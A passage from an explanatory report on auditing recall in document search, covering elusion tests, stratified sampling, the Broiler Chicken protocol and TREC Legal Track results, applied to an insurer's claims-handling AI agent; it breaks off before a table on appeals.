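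Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, makes the same criticism of "accept-on-zero" tests and adds that they are biased in practice. Dimm calculates that they require reviewing about 12/prevalence documents, compared with about 400/prevalence for the usual estimate of recall. If the claims agent's 30 documents are the only relevant ones in the store, prevalence is 0.015%, and the usual estimate would need about 2.7 million documents, over 13 times as many as the store holds. Dimm proposes testing in stages, so that the amount of review depends on the recall the search achieved.

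The insurer might prefer to concentrate on documents that are more likely to matter. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the excluded pool into groups, sample each at a different rate and add up the bounds. Suppose 2,000 excluded documents mention the customer or the address. Reading all of them is probably the best way to find the plumber's report, but if the budget is 3,000 documents, that leaves only 1,000 for the other 197,500. If the auditor finds nothing relevant in either group, the bound on missed documents rises from 197 to 589, and the lowest plausible recall falls from 13% to 5%. The targeted audit is more likely to find a material document that was missed, but it gives a weaker guarantee about the total number missed.

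### How a low elusion rate can hide low recall

An elusion rate *e* translates into a recall of *R*/(*R* + *eN*₀), where *R* is the number of relevant documents the search found.

ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article from a professional body for e-discovery specialists, uses two reviews to show how much *R* matters. In each, lawyers leave 100,000 documents unread, sample 383 of them and find five relevant ones. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.4% to 3%, which means about 400 to 3,000 of the unread documents are relevant. Recall is therefore between 91% and 99% in the review where the lawyers had already found 30,000 relevant documents, and between 57% and 91% in the one where they had found 4,000.

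The article therefore recommends working backwards from the recall target. If 4,000 relevant documents have been found, 75% recall allows 1,333 misses, or an elusion rate of 1.33%. A sample of 1,078 unretrieved documents is enough to show that recall is at least 75% if no more than seven of them are relevant. In the article's example, the lawyers find three, which puts recall between 83% and 99%.

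Legal protocols often use a standard sample size instead. Oard and Webber trace one common figure, 2,399 documents, to the goal of "95% ± 2%", meaning a 95% confidence interval that extends at most two percentage points on either side of the estimate. This margin usually applies to prevalence or elusion, not recall. In the claims agent's excluded pool, two percentage points is 3,990 documents, or 133 times the number the agent found.

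Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object that describing a sample by its margin of error makes recall estimates sound more precise than they are. Suppose an auditor samples 2,400 documents from a whole collection in which 1% are relevant. About 24 of the sampled documents will be relevant, and the recall estimate depends only on those. If the search retrieved 18 of them, estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53% to 90%. Grossman and Cormack conclude that samples of this size may reveal a major failure "but cannot guarantee success".

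They also argue that recall is suited to comparing search methods under controlled conditions, and that nobody can measure it precisely for a single legal search. The claims agent's example supports them, but the lawsuit suggests they are too pessimistic about searches that find many relevant documents, since a floor of 88% is precise enough to be useful. That floor depends on correct judgments, however, and Grossman and Cormack warn that assessors who know how colleagues coded a document judge it unreliably.

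### When nobody has reviewed the whole retrieved set

Both worked cases assume that someone has judged every retrieved document. If the retrieved set is too large for that, the auditor can sample it too, and calculate a lower bound on the relevant documents found as well as an upper bound on those missed:

recall ≥ lower bound on found / (lower bound on found + upper bound on missed)

The chances of error add up, so an auditor who wants 95% confidence overall can allow 2.5% for each bound.

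Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. The auditor samples 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, so the search found an estimated 6,000 relevant sentences, with a lower bound of 4,983. The auditor also samples 300 of the 70,000 excluded sentences. If none is relevant, the search missed at most 853 relevant sentences, and recall is at least 4,983/5,836, or 85%. If one is relevant, the maximum missed rises to 1,287 and minimum recall falls to 79%. If two are relevant, minimum recall falls to 75%.

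Sampling the two pools separately is also more efficient than sampling the whole corpus. Oard and Webber describe a search with 50% recall and 50% precision that retrieves 5,000 of 500,000 documents. With 2,400 judgments to estimate the number of relevant documents, assigning 10% of them to the retrieved set narrows the range of likely estimates by almost a quarter compared with sampling the whole corpus at random. But ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the excluded pool can overstate recall.

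### Why normal-approximation intervals fail

A common shortcut is to estimate recall and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that estimates from repeated samples follow a normal distribution. The TREC Legal Track reported its recall intervals this way. Webber shows that the method becomes unreliable when the sample of documents not retrieved contains few relevant ones.

The formula works worst when the sample contains no relevant documents, because it estimates the uncertainty from the variation in the sample, which is then zero. For the claims agent, it would give a recall of 100% plus or minus zero, although the true figure could be as low as 13%.

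The normal interval also extends equally far on both sides of the estimate, even where the true uncertainty is lopsided. For one team in the 2009 Legal Track with an estimated recall of 78%, the normal interval ran from 49% to 107%, while the method Webber recommends gave 45% to 93%.

The recall estimate can be biased. Webber gives an example in which a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 others among the 100,000 documents it excludes, so its recall is 25%. If an auditor samples 100 retrieved documents and 100 excluded ones, the estimates average 31% over repeated samples. About one sample in 20 contains no relevant excluded documents, which makes the estimate 100%.

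To measure how often the intervals fail, Webber simulated searches with the sizes and prevalences typical of the Legal Track. The 95% normal-approximation intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. Adding one relevant and one irrelevant document to each sample count, a standard correction, raised this to 90%.

Webber's preferred method starts with a range of possible numbers of relevant documents in each pool and updates it using the sample. It then draws 40,000 pairs of plausible totals, calculates recall for each pair and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the simulations, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, but they were 28 percentage points wide on average.

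That 95% is an average over many kinds of search, so the method could do worse for a particular one. Webber left intervals with guaranteed minimum coverage, including one-sided lower bounds on recall, to future work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari provide such bounds, which hold at least 95% of the time for any search. This guarantee makes the bounds somewhat cautious, but it suits an overseer who needs a minimum recall figure better than an average does.

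The shortcut works reasonably well when the sample contains many relevant documents. In the lawsuit, the sample contained 30, and the lowest plausible recall is 88.5% using a one-sided normal bound, compared with 88.1% using the exact method.

### Why repairing a search requires a new sample

An auditor who finds missed documents can improve the search, perhaps by adding synonyms or returning more results, but cannot then certify the search with the same judgments used to improve it. All of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees require separate judgments for the two tasks.

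In the lawsuit, suppose the lawyers study the 30 missed documents in their sample and add search terms that retrieve exactly those 30. If they reuse the sample, its remaining 2,970 documents are all irrelevant, because the new terms were chosen to retrieve the relevant ones. The formula then gives an estimate of at most about 180 missed documents and a recall of at least 99%. But if the original search missed 1,800 relevant documents, the new search still misses 1,770, and its actual recall is 91%.

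They can use the 30 documents to improve the search, but they then have to freeze the new version and draw a fresh sample. Even a pass or fail result alone can influence how they redesign the search. Repeated audits also make it more likely that an inadequate search will pass. If a search falls just short of the target and has a 5% chance of passing each audit, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. An auditor who plans for ten rounds can divide the 5% risk equally among them in advance. To show an elusion rate of 1% or less, each round then needs a sample of 528 documents with no relevant ones, instead of 299.

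The auditor can also compare several versions of a search in one audit if they choose the versions beforehand. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with three versions that select 15%, 30% and 38% of a corpus. For each version, a sample of 300 excluded items contains no relevant ones. Together, the results show that the versions missed relevant items equal to at most 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the corpus, respectively. If the target is 1%, the last two versions pass, and the auditor can choose the one that selects 30% because it leaves fewer items to review.

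If each wider version includes everything the narrower ones select, and the auditor has set the target in advance, the auditor doesn't need to divide the 5%. They test the widest version first, continue to narrower ones until one fails, and use the last that passed. They can end up with an inadequate version only if the first inadequate one they test passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

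For a single finished claim, the retrieved set is already fixed, so a random sample drawn afterwards meets the condition. If the agent searches again, it may retrieve different documents, but the bound applies only to the original set.

### What a bound over many queries leaves unknown

For retrieval-augmented systems, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose sampling query-passage pairs. A pair belongs to the excluded pool if the system did not return that passage for that query. It counts as relevant if the passage contains evidence needed to answer the query correctly.

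This definition is stricter than relevance in a lawsuit and closer to what the insurer cares about, but it makes high recall harder to demonstrate. If only three of the agent's 30 documents contained required evidence, there could still be as many as 197 misses even if a sample of 3,000 unretrieved documents contained none. The lowest plausible recall would then be 3/200, or 1.5%.

Sampling pairs lets an auditor spread one sample over many decisions. Suppose the insurer's agent handles 1,000 claims and, for each claim, finds 30 relevant documents and excludes 199,500 others. If each document counts as one passage, there are 199.5 million excluded claim-passage pairs. If a sample of 3,000 pairs contains no relevant ones, the agent could still plausibly have missed up to about 199,000 relevant pairs, or 199 per claim on average, so the lowest plausible recall across all the claims is again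 13%. This estimate requires 3,000 judgments in total instead of 3,000 per claim.

The saving comes from giving up any guarantee about a particular claim. Suppose each of the 1,000 claims has 30 relevant documents, and the agent finds all of them for 990 claims and none for the other ten. Its overall recall is 99%, but it decided ten claims with no relevant evidence. An audit could show that overall recall was high without revealing those ten failures, since a sample of 3,000 pairs includes only about three from each claim.

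Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari acknowledge that relevant pairs may be rare in a large corpus, and suggest that separate bounds for each query may be more meaningful. The insurer would then be back to sampling thousands of documents per claim. If it wanted 95% confidence that all 1,000 bounds held at once, it would have to divide the 5% chance of error among them. To match the bound from a clean sample of 3,000, it would need to sample about 9,900 documents per claim, or 9.9 million in all.

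## Why every stage of a search must be sampled

An elusion test samples only the documents that the search excluded, so it misses relevant documents that the search returned but that an agent never opened or a lawyer wrongly coded as not relevant. To estimate how much relevant material survived the whole process, an auditor has to sample each group the process discarded and the group it kept.

### Where a legal review loses documents

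Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, divide a collection into four groups:

- documents that reviewers coded relevant
- documents that reviewers coded not relevant
- documents that TAR software excluded, so nobody reviewed them
- documents that keywords excluded before the software ran

Relevant documents in any of the last three groups are losses. The usual elusion test samples only the documents the software excluded. The documents that reviewers coded relevant also need checking, because some are not relevant, and counting those as finds overstates recall.

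Grossman and Cormack's protocol assumes that someone has already checked the collection for completeness.

### Weighting the samples

Statisticians call these groups strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each is stratified sampling. If a stratum contains *N* documents and the auditor samples *n* of them, each sampled document stands for *N*/*n* documents. If *r* of the sampled documents are relevant, then:

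estimated relevant documents in the stratum = *r* × *N*/*n*

Estimated recall is the estimated number of relevant documents among those coded relevant, divided by the estimated number of relevant documents across all the strata. The sample counts need to be weighted because auditors sample the strata at very different rates, so adding up the raw counts would give the wrong answer.

The best-known design of this kind comes from the *Broiler Chicken* case, an American antitrust lawsuit. Maura Grossman, the court-appointed special master for technical disputes, wrote the order in January 2018. It required a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had coded relevant, 500 that they had coded not relevant and 2,000 that they had never reviewed. An expert on the case had to judge all 3,000 in mixed order, without knowing which of the three groups each document came from. Otherwise the expert might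 expect documents from the discard pile to be irrelevant and judge them accordingly.

Grossman and Cormack later adapted the order into a general protocol with samples of 400, 400 and 1,600 documents, plus another 1,600 if keywords were first used to exclude documents. They explain that a sample of 400 estimates the relevant share of a reviewed stratum to within five percentage points, which is precise enough when that share is 70% or even 10%. The unreviewed documents need a larger sample because their relevant share should be far smaller, and a sample of 400 could easily contain no relevant ones.

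### One review, two recall figures

In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, the e-discovery consultant Douglas Forrest applies the *Broiler Chicken* sample sizes to a hypothetical review of five million documents.

| | Coded relevant | Coded not relevant | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Documents each sampled one stands for | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
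| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column. It assumes that all 250,000 documents coded relevant are relevant, adds the 80,000 estimated misses, and gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. The full design gives 225,000/605,000, or 37%. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the 95% interval around the 37% estimate is about 35% to 40%.

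Most of the difference comes from the 300,000 relevant documents that reviewers read and rejected. Correcting only for the documents they wrongly accepted would lower recall from 76% to 74%.

Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases, and plaintiffs benefit when a court finds that the other side's search was inadequate. The example is also extreme, because 40% of the documents the reviewers rejected are relevant. Grossman and Cormack suggest that 10% might be typical. At that rate, the reviewers would have rejected 75,000 relevant documents, and recall would be 59%. The elusion test would still give 76%, as it would at any other rate.

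### Comparisons on real documents

In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit over the failure of a large insurance company. They grouped the other side's 55 requests into ten topics. Experienced barristers searched for each topic twice, once with a leading provider's TAR tool and once with a tool built by their co-authors Grossman and Cormack. The plan was to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

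The researchers then estimated the provider's recall in three ways. The barristers who had done the review judged an elusion sample, and an independent reviewer judged the same sample. An independent reviewer also judged a stratified sample blind. The lawsuit settled before the team could finish, so only six topics have all three estimates.

| Topic | Elusion test, original barristers | Elusion test, independent reviewer | Stratified sample |
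|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's reserves | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| Claims handling | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| Underwriting and pricing | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| Audit work | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| Dealings with a related entity | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| Financing and guarantees | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The barristers' elusion tests gave a higher recall than the stratified sample on five of the six topics, by 16 to 36 percentage points. On the sixth, underwriting and pricing, the elusion test gave a recall 14 points lower.

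The other tool's results support the lower figure for the first topic. With the provider's tool, the barristers coded about 13,000 documents relevant. If that were 94% of the total, fewer than 1,000 relevant documents would remain, but the same team coded about 19,000 documents relevant with the other tool.

One reason elusion tests mislead, according to O'Halloran and colleagues, is that people who have just finished a review have an incentive not to find anything it missed. That doesn't seem to be the main problem. If it were, an independent reviewer would usually have found more missed documents, which would have lowered estimated recall. With independent judging, the estimate fell on three of the ten topics, rose on six and stayed the same on one. The elusion test also still gave a higher recall than the stratified sample on four of the six topics in the table.

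The drop from 91% to 40% on financing shows how much can depend on a few judgments. The barristers had coded only about 1,100 documents as relevant to that topic. If the elusion sample was the paper's typical size of 2,395 documents, each relevant document in it represented about 69 in the pool.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence against elusion tests. Grossman and Cormack own the trademark on their method, and Grossman wrote the order that the stratified test follows. The paper's formula for recall also counts relevant documents "in the sample" without mentioning weights, although the researchers say they used the *Broiler Chicken* calculation, which includes weights.

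*Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a June 2026 working paper from the law firm Redgrave, makes a newer comparison, between two reviews of 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In one review, 24 people worked with Relativity's active-learning software, a form of TAR that keeps retraining on reviewers' decisions. In the other, a lawyer used Relativity's generative AI tool. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, says the researchers deliberately chose a difficult set of documents. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

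The active-learning review had a recall of 100% by its own elusion test, because the sample from the discard pile contained no relevant documents. An expert also judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole population, without knowing how either review had classified them. The expert found 73 relevant documents, and the review had identified only 64% of them. With so few relevant documents, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 75%, but even the upper end is far below 100%.

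The Redgrave authors, whom Forrest quotes, explain that both figures are correct but measure different things. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a relevant document, that document is no longer in the discard pile, so the elusion test can't find it. The software also learns from the wrong decision. They therefore attribute the 64% to the whole process, including the reviewers and their quality checks, rather than to the software alone.

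The expert's judgments were not perfect either. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, points out that the expert changed ten documents from not relevant to relevant after reading the AI tool's reasoning, and nobody tested whether such reasoning could also have led the expert to abandon a correct judgment. Relativity also has a commercial interest, since it makes both tools and offers the study for download as *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. That is a reason for caution about the generative tool's recall of 88%, but it matters less for the gap between 100% and 64%, which reflects badly on a test of Relativity's own older product.

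### The case for a simpler test

In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues argue for simpler tests. Three of the five authors work at Relativity. They argue that the effort spent on validation, like the search itself, should be proportionate to the case. They see the discard pile as the main concern in an active-learning review, because the software sends reviewers the documents it scores highly and they may never see a relevant document with a low score. They also argue that stratified sampling adds complexity that most cases don't need.

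This argument works best when the reviewers are accurate. But Ahmadia and colleagues themselves warn that human reviewers can miss a large share of relevant documents, and cite a study in which reviewers missed about half of the relevant documents that a generative AI system found. Reviewers who use TAR software can make the same mistakes.

Sampling every stage also need not take many more judgments. *Broiler Chicken* requires 3,000, compared with about 2,400 for a typical elusion test, and Grossman and Cormack's version requires 2,400 if there was no keyword filter. The auditor does lose some precision about the excluded pool. When an elusion sample contains no relevant documents, the 95% upper confidence bound on the elusion rate is 0.12% for a sample of 2,400 and 0.19% for a sample of 1,600.

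The two sides disagree less than it first appears. For most reviews, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend one random sample of the whole population, judged blind, which would also catch reviewers' errors. In Forrest's example, a random sample of 3,000 from the five million documents would contain about 363 relevant ones, and the reviewers would have correctly coded about 135 of those. Estimated recall would again be 37%, with a margin of error of five percentage points, compared with two or three for the stratified design. Many lawyers would reasonably accept the wider margin in exchange for a simpler procedure.

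The insurer could not do the same. A random sample of 3,000 from its 200,000 documents would include only seven or eight of the 500 that the claims agent retrieved, and probably none of the 30 relevant ones. When relevant documents are this rare, the auditor has to sample the retrieved set separately.

### Multiplying the stages

End-to-end recall is the share of all relevant documents that survive every stage. A single stage's recall is the share it keeps of the relevant documents that reach it. Multiplying the stage recalls gives end-to-end recall. If a keyword search keeps 50% of the relevant documents and TAR then keeps 70% of those, end-to-end recall is 50% × 70%, or 35%.

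Moderate losses at each stage compound. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if keyword search, TAR and human review each have 70% recall, end-to-end recall is 34%. With 85% at each stage, it is 61%, or 72% without the keyword stage. They therefore advise skipping the keyword filter before TAR where cost allows.

Multiplying the stages' recall rates gives the recall of the whole search only if each rate is measured on the documents that the previous stage let through. Suppose a store contains 100 relevant documents. Keywords keep 50 of them, and the software, tested separately on the whole store, finds 70 of the 100. Multiplying these rates gives 35 documents, but the two stages together could find more or fewer. If documents that use the expected words are easy for both stages, the software might find 45 of the 50. If the software is good mainly at finding documents that the keywords exclude,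 it might find only 20.

A stratified sample avoids this problem because it estimates how many of the relevant documents each stage of the actual process kept. In Forrest's example, the software sent reviewers 525,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of 87%. The reviewers correctly coded 225,000 of those, or 43%, so the combined recall was 37%. The elusion test's figure of 76% matches none of these three rates.

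Knowing the recall of each stage also shows which stage to fix. A better ranking algorithm could raise the software's 87% recall, but it would do little for this review because the main problem is the reviewers' decisions. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) therefore has separate checks for documents excluded by search terms, documents excluded by metadata such as dates, and the review itself.

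### The stages of an agent's search

An agent's search can have five stages. A pre-filter limits the search by date, customer, file type or access rights. The retriever picks candidates from what is left, and a re-ranker, a slower and usually more accurate model, rescores them and keeps the best. The agent then chooses which documents to open and which of those to use as evidence.

Suppose the insurer's store contains 60 documents relevant to the kitchen claim, and every stage of the search loses some of them. The 500 documents left after re-ranking are the retrieved set, which contains the same 30 relevant documents as before.

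| Stage | Documents entering | Documents kept | Relevant entering | Relevant kept | Stage recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filter | 200,000 | 80,000 | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Retriever | 80,000 | 2,000 | 48 | 36 | 75% |
| Re-ranker | 2,000 | 500 | 36 | 30 | 83% |
| Documents opened | 500 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Evidence used | 40 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 80% |

Every stage has a recall of at least 50%, but end-to-end recall is 20% (12 of 60 relevant documents). A perfect elusion test of the whole excluded pool would estimate recall at 50%, because it would count all 30 relevant documents in the retrieved set as found. If the auditor sampled only from the 80,000 documents that passed the pre-filter, the test would also miss the 12 relevant documents that the filter removed, and would estimate recall at 63%.

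The auditor assigns each document to a stratum according to the stage at which the search dropped it, and puts the documents the agent used in their own stratum. Agents search repeatedly, so a document may be dropped for one query and kept for another. The auditor can classify such a document by the furthest stage it reached in any search.

The last two stages are harder to separate than the table suggests. An agent can rely on an extract without opening the document. It can also base a decision partly on a document it read but didn't cite, so citations are only a rough guide to which documents it used. If an agent often relies on extracts, the auditor can treat "opened or used" as one stage.

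Half of the 48 lost documents are among the 1,988 that the re-ranker dropped, the agent never opened, or the agent opened but didn't use. These 1,988 make up only 1% of the store, and an assessor reading 20 to 25 documents an hour could read them all in 80 to 100 hours. Reading a whole stratum gives each document a weight of one and removes sampling error, though not mistakes in judging relevance. The other 24 lost documents are spread over 198,000, and a random sample of 3,000 from that group would probably contain none of the 24.

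A loss at a late stage may not matter, for example if the agent left a document unopened because it had already read another copy. But documents lost at late stages are the easiest to test for materiality, because the auditor can identify them all from the logs.

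## What the TREC Legal Track found about measuring recall

The TREC Legal Track tested how well teams could find the relevant documents in large collections. Most systems that estimated their own recall were badly wrong. The official measurements had problems too, because they often depended on how assessors judged a few documents that no team had retrieved.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

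The best-known evidence that searchers overestimate their recall is older than the track. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested IBM's STAIRS search software on just under 40,000 documents from a large corporate lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) identified the lawsuit as a $237 million dispute over the building of San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system.

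The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case ran the searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. For each request, they graded the results and asked for more until they stated in writing that the search had passed that level.

Blair and Maron measured recall for 40 of the requests. It averaged 20%, and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Precision averaged 79%.

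True recall was probably even lower. For most requests, less than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. Blair and Maron instead sampled where they most expected to find missed documents. If a query required four terms, for example, they sampled documents that contained three but not the fourth. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them. The estimate left out any relevant documents elsewhere, and Blair and Maron thought they might have found less than half of what the lawyers had missed.

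The searches failed mainly because people described the same thing in different words. Employees who might have been to blame for an accident called it an "unfortunate situation". "Trap correction" also appeared in documents as "wire warp", the "shunt correction system" and the "Roman circle method". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing the different terms for that one subject and stopped only because they ran out of time.

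The lawyers didn't notice how much they had missed because about four in five of the documents they received were relevant. Blair calls this mistake the "fallacy of abundance", a term from the information scientist Don Swanson. Finding plenty on a subject makes it seem that little is left to find. Salton (1986) responded that STAIRS was typical of the text search systems then in use, which may excuse the software but doesn't explain why the lawyers believed their recall was almost four times as high as it was. Dense retrieval handles paraphrases better than STAIRS did, but an agent that sees only its own results can make the same mistake.

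Blair warns that the less effort evaluators put into looking for missed documents, the fewer they find and the higher the recall they report.

### How the track measured recall

TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a long-running series of search experiments organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its Legal Track looked for missed documents across the whole collection. The closest match to a real lawsuit was the Interactive task, which took its final form in 2008. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, describe how it worked:

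1. Lawyers wrote a mock complaint and a set of document requests. Each request became a "topic".
2. A senior lawyer, the Topic Authority, decided what counted as relevant to a topic. Each team could question the Topic Authority for up to ten hours.
3. Each team searched the collection by any method it liked and submitted every document it considered relevant.
4. The organisers divided the collection into strata according to which teams had submitted each document. Five teams gave up to 32 strata, including one for documents that no team had submitted. They drew a random sample from each.
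5. Law students, other volunteers or professional reviewers judged the samples. This was the first-pass assessment.
6. Teams could appeal any judgment they thought was wrong, and the Topic Authority made the final decision.

The organisers then weighted the samples to estimate each team's recall, as in any stratified design. From 2009 the Interactive task used emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. An email and its attachments counted as one message.

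### Recall in the 2010 experiment

In 2010, twelve teams searched 455,449 messages for those relevant to four topics. The table uses results from *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues. A run is one team's submission on one topic.

| Topic | Estimated relevant messages | Lowest and highest recall | Relevant messages in the sample that no team submitted | Messages each one stood for |
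|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301: oil and gas drilling | 18,973 | 1.9%–23.9% | 72 of 3,075 | 136 |
| 302: responses to spills | 575 | 9.0%–20.0% | 3 of 3,800 | 119 |
| 303: lobbying | 12,124 | 13.4%–80.1% | 7 of 2,750 | 150 |
| 304: legally privileged messages | 20,176 | 7.2%–71.5% | 44 of 3,275 | 122 |

No run on topics 301 or 302 found even a quarter of the relevant messages, while the best run on topic 303 found 80%. Cormack and colleagues suggest that the Topic Authority for 301 took a broad view of relevance that no team fully captured.

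For topic 301, the organisers judged a sample of 3,075 of the 417,092 messages that no team had submitted. Each relevant message in the sample therefore counted as about 136 relevant messages that the teams had missed. The organisers found 72, which represent about 9,800 missed messages, so even the pooled results of all five teams would have contained only about half of the relevant messages.

High precision again did not indicate high recall. The most precise run on topic 301 had a precision of 87% and a recall of 2.7%. The team that submitted it had also spent more than seven hours with the Topic Authority, longer than any other team on the topic.

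When relevant documents are rare, a recall estimate can depend heavily on a few relevance judgments, as it did for Topic 302. The sample of messages that no team submitted contained only three relevant ones, but these account for about 356 of the estimated 575 relevant messages. The best team's estimated recall would have risen from 20% to 25% if the Topic Authority had rejected one of the three, and to 52% if it had rejected all three. The published 95% interval for this team, 6% to 34%, accounts for sampling error but not for wrong judgments.

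Cormack and colleagues also checked whether teams' habits were related to their scores, which combined precision and recall. Time spent with the Topic Authority had no clear relationship with a team's score, but the number of documents a team read correlated with it at 0.72 across the 22 runs. The teams that read the most were mostly working on the lobbying topic, where scores were generally higher, so the correlation doesn't show that reading more would have helped on other topics.

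### How well systems estimated their own recall

The 2010 track also had a Learning task, which tested whether a system could accurately estimate how complete its own search was. For each of eight topics, teams received a seed set of a few hundred to nearly two thousand documents already marked relevant or not relevant. Their systems then had to estimate the probability that each of the 685,592 documents in the collection was relevant. This task counted emails and attachments as separate documents.

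These probabilities imply a recall estimate. If a reviewer reads the *k* documents that the system ranks highest, then:

estimated recall = sum of the probabilities of the top *k* documents / sum of the probabilities of all documents

To measure actual recall, the organisers drew a stratified sample of about 2,700 documents per topic. Three volunteers with legal training judged each document, and the organisers used the majority judgment. The table compares estimated and measured recall for some of the 20 runs, averaged over the eight topics, when *k* is 20,000.

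| Run | Estimated recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Democritus University, first version | 86.5% | 29.9% |
| Democritus University, second version | 69.5% | 29.9% |
| Democritus University, third version | 43.0% | 29.9% |
| Open Text, first version | 68.8% | 43.9% |
| Open Text, second version | 38.6% | 38.2% |
| Xerox | 51.7% | 49.8% |
| RMIT University | 10.6% | 39.8% |
| Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb | 8.0% | 42.5% |

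Thirteen of the 20 runs overestimated their recall and seven underestimated it. Only three estimates were within three percentage points of the measured recall. The three Democritus runs had the same measured recall on every topic, so their rankings were almost certainly the same. They differed only in how they turned the rankings into probabilities, which moved the recall estimate from 43% to 86.5%.

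A system's recall estimate could be close at one cutoff and poor at another. Open Text's second version was almost exact for the top 20,000 documents, but for the top 200,000 it estimated 97% when its measured recall was 80%. Xerox's estimates were within five percentage points of its measured recall at all four cutoffs in the overview. Cormack and colleagues conclude that systems at the time were "particularly poor" at helping users decide when to stop.

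The seed sets probably made the task harder because they were not random samples. For one topic, 71% of the seed documents were relevant, compared with an estimated 0.9% of the collection. A system that learned from them had little direct evidence of how rare relevant documents were in the rest of the collection.

The measured figures are not exact either. For one topic, the 95% interval for the number of relevant documents ran from 479 to 4,608, and for another, one run's measured recall was 100.6%. But averaging over eight topics reduces this error, which is unlikely to explain differences of 30 to 55 points.

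An agent that says its search was complete is making the same kind of estimate with less information. The systems in the Learning task scored every document, but the claims agent has read none of the 199,500 documents in its excluded pool. Its results look the same whether it has missed two relevant documents or 200.

The errors are also likely to share a cause. If an agent doesn't know that "weeping joint" can mean a slow leak, it won't search for the phrase or suspect that it has missed anything, so asking it whether it is sure won't help.

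An overseer should therefore give such a statement little weight until someone has tested it. Today's language models may estimate their recall better than the systems of 2010 did, and Xerox's results show that good estimates are possible. A test would compare an agent's statements with recall measured by sampling, over many searches of the same kind. Even if the agent's estimates were accurate on average, its estimate for any one claim could still be wrong. Xerox's measured recall at 20,000 documents ranged from 16% to 87.5% between topics, and the overview reports Xerox's estimates only as averages.

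In 2011, its last year, the track ran only a learning task. Teams could now ask the Topic Authority to judge up to 1,000 documents per topic (Grossman, Cormack and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2011 Legal Track*). The later Total Recall Track tested methods that aim for nearly 100% recall with a human assessor's help (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017, *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*).

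### How often assessors disagreed

All these recall figures depend on people's judgments of relevance. To see how consistent the judgments were, the organisers of the 2010 Interactive task had professional reviewers judge 2,769 messages twice. The two judgments agreed 91% of the time.

That figure is misleading because most of the messages were obviously irrelevant. Of the 502 messages judged relevant at least once, only 253 were judged relevant both times, an overlap of 50%. Topic 302 had the highest agreement, 96%, but also the lowest overlap, 31%, because so few of its messages were relevant.

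An overlap of 50% makes even a perfect search look incomplete. If a search returned exactly the messages judged relevant the first time, its recall measured against the second set of judgments would be only about two-thirds. The same firm made both judgments on each topic, and the same person may sometimes have made both, so two separate firms might have disagreed more.

The Topic Authorities then reviewed some of the first-pass judgments without knowing what the reviewers had decided or whether anyone had appealed.

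| Source of the judgment | Reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed by a team | 1,718 | 38% |
| Not appealed (all) | 884 | 24% |
| Not appealed: the two judgments conflicted | 167 | 51% |
| Not appealed: the two judgments agreed | 120 | 7.5% |

For the second row, the organisers deliberately chose many messages on which the two judgments conflicted, and most of the others came from strata where the teams had disagreed. The 24% error rate therefore can't be generalised to all unappealed judgments. The 7.5% is a better guide to messages on which reviewers were consistent.

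Earlier checks by the track found similar disagreement. When new assessors re-judged documents that others had marked relevant, they agreed on only 64% of them in 2007 and 62% in 2008. Blair and Maron, by contrast, sent their two lawyers some of the same documents several times, and the lawyers never switched a document between relevant and irrelevant. Those lawyers were judging whether documents were useful for a case they knew well, while most TREC assessors were applying someone else's definition of relevance to an invented lawsuit. An insurer may therefore get more consistent judgments from someone who handles such claims than from an outside reviewer.

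### How appeals changed the recall estimates

In the 2009 Interactive task, appeals drastically changed some recall figures. Hedin and colleagues publish the sample counts before and after appeals, which are enough to calculate what each team's recall would have been without the appeals. The table gives the results for the best run on each of five topics.

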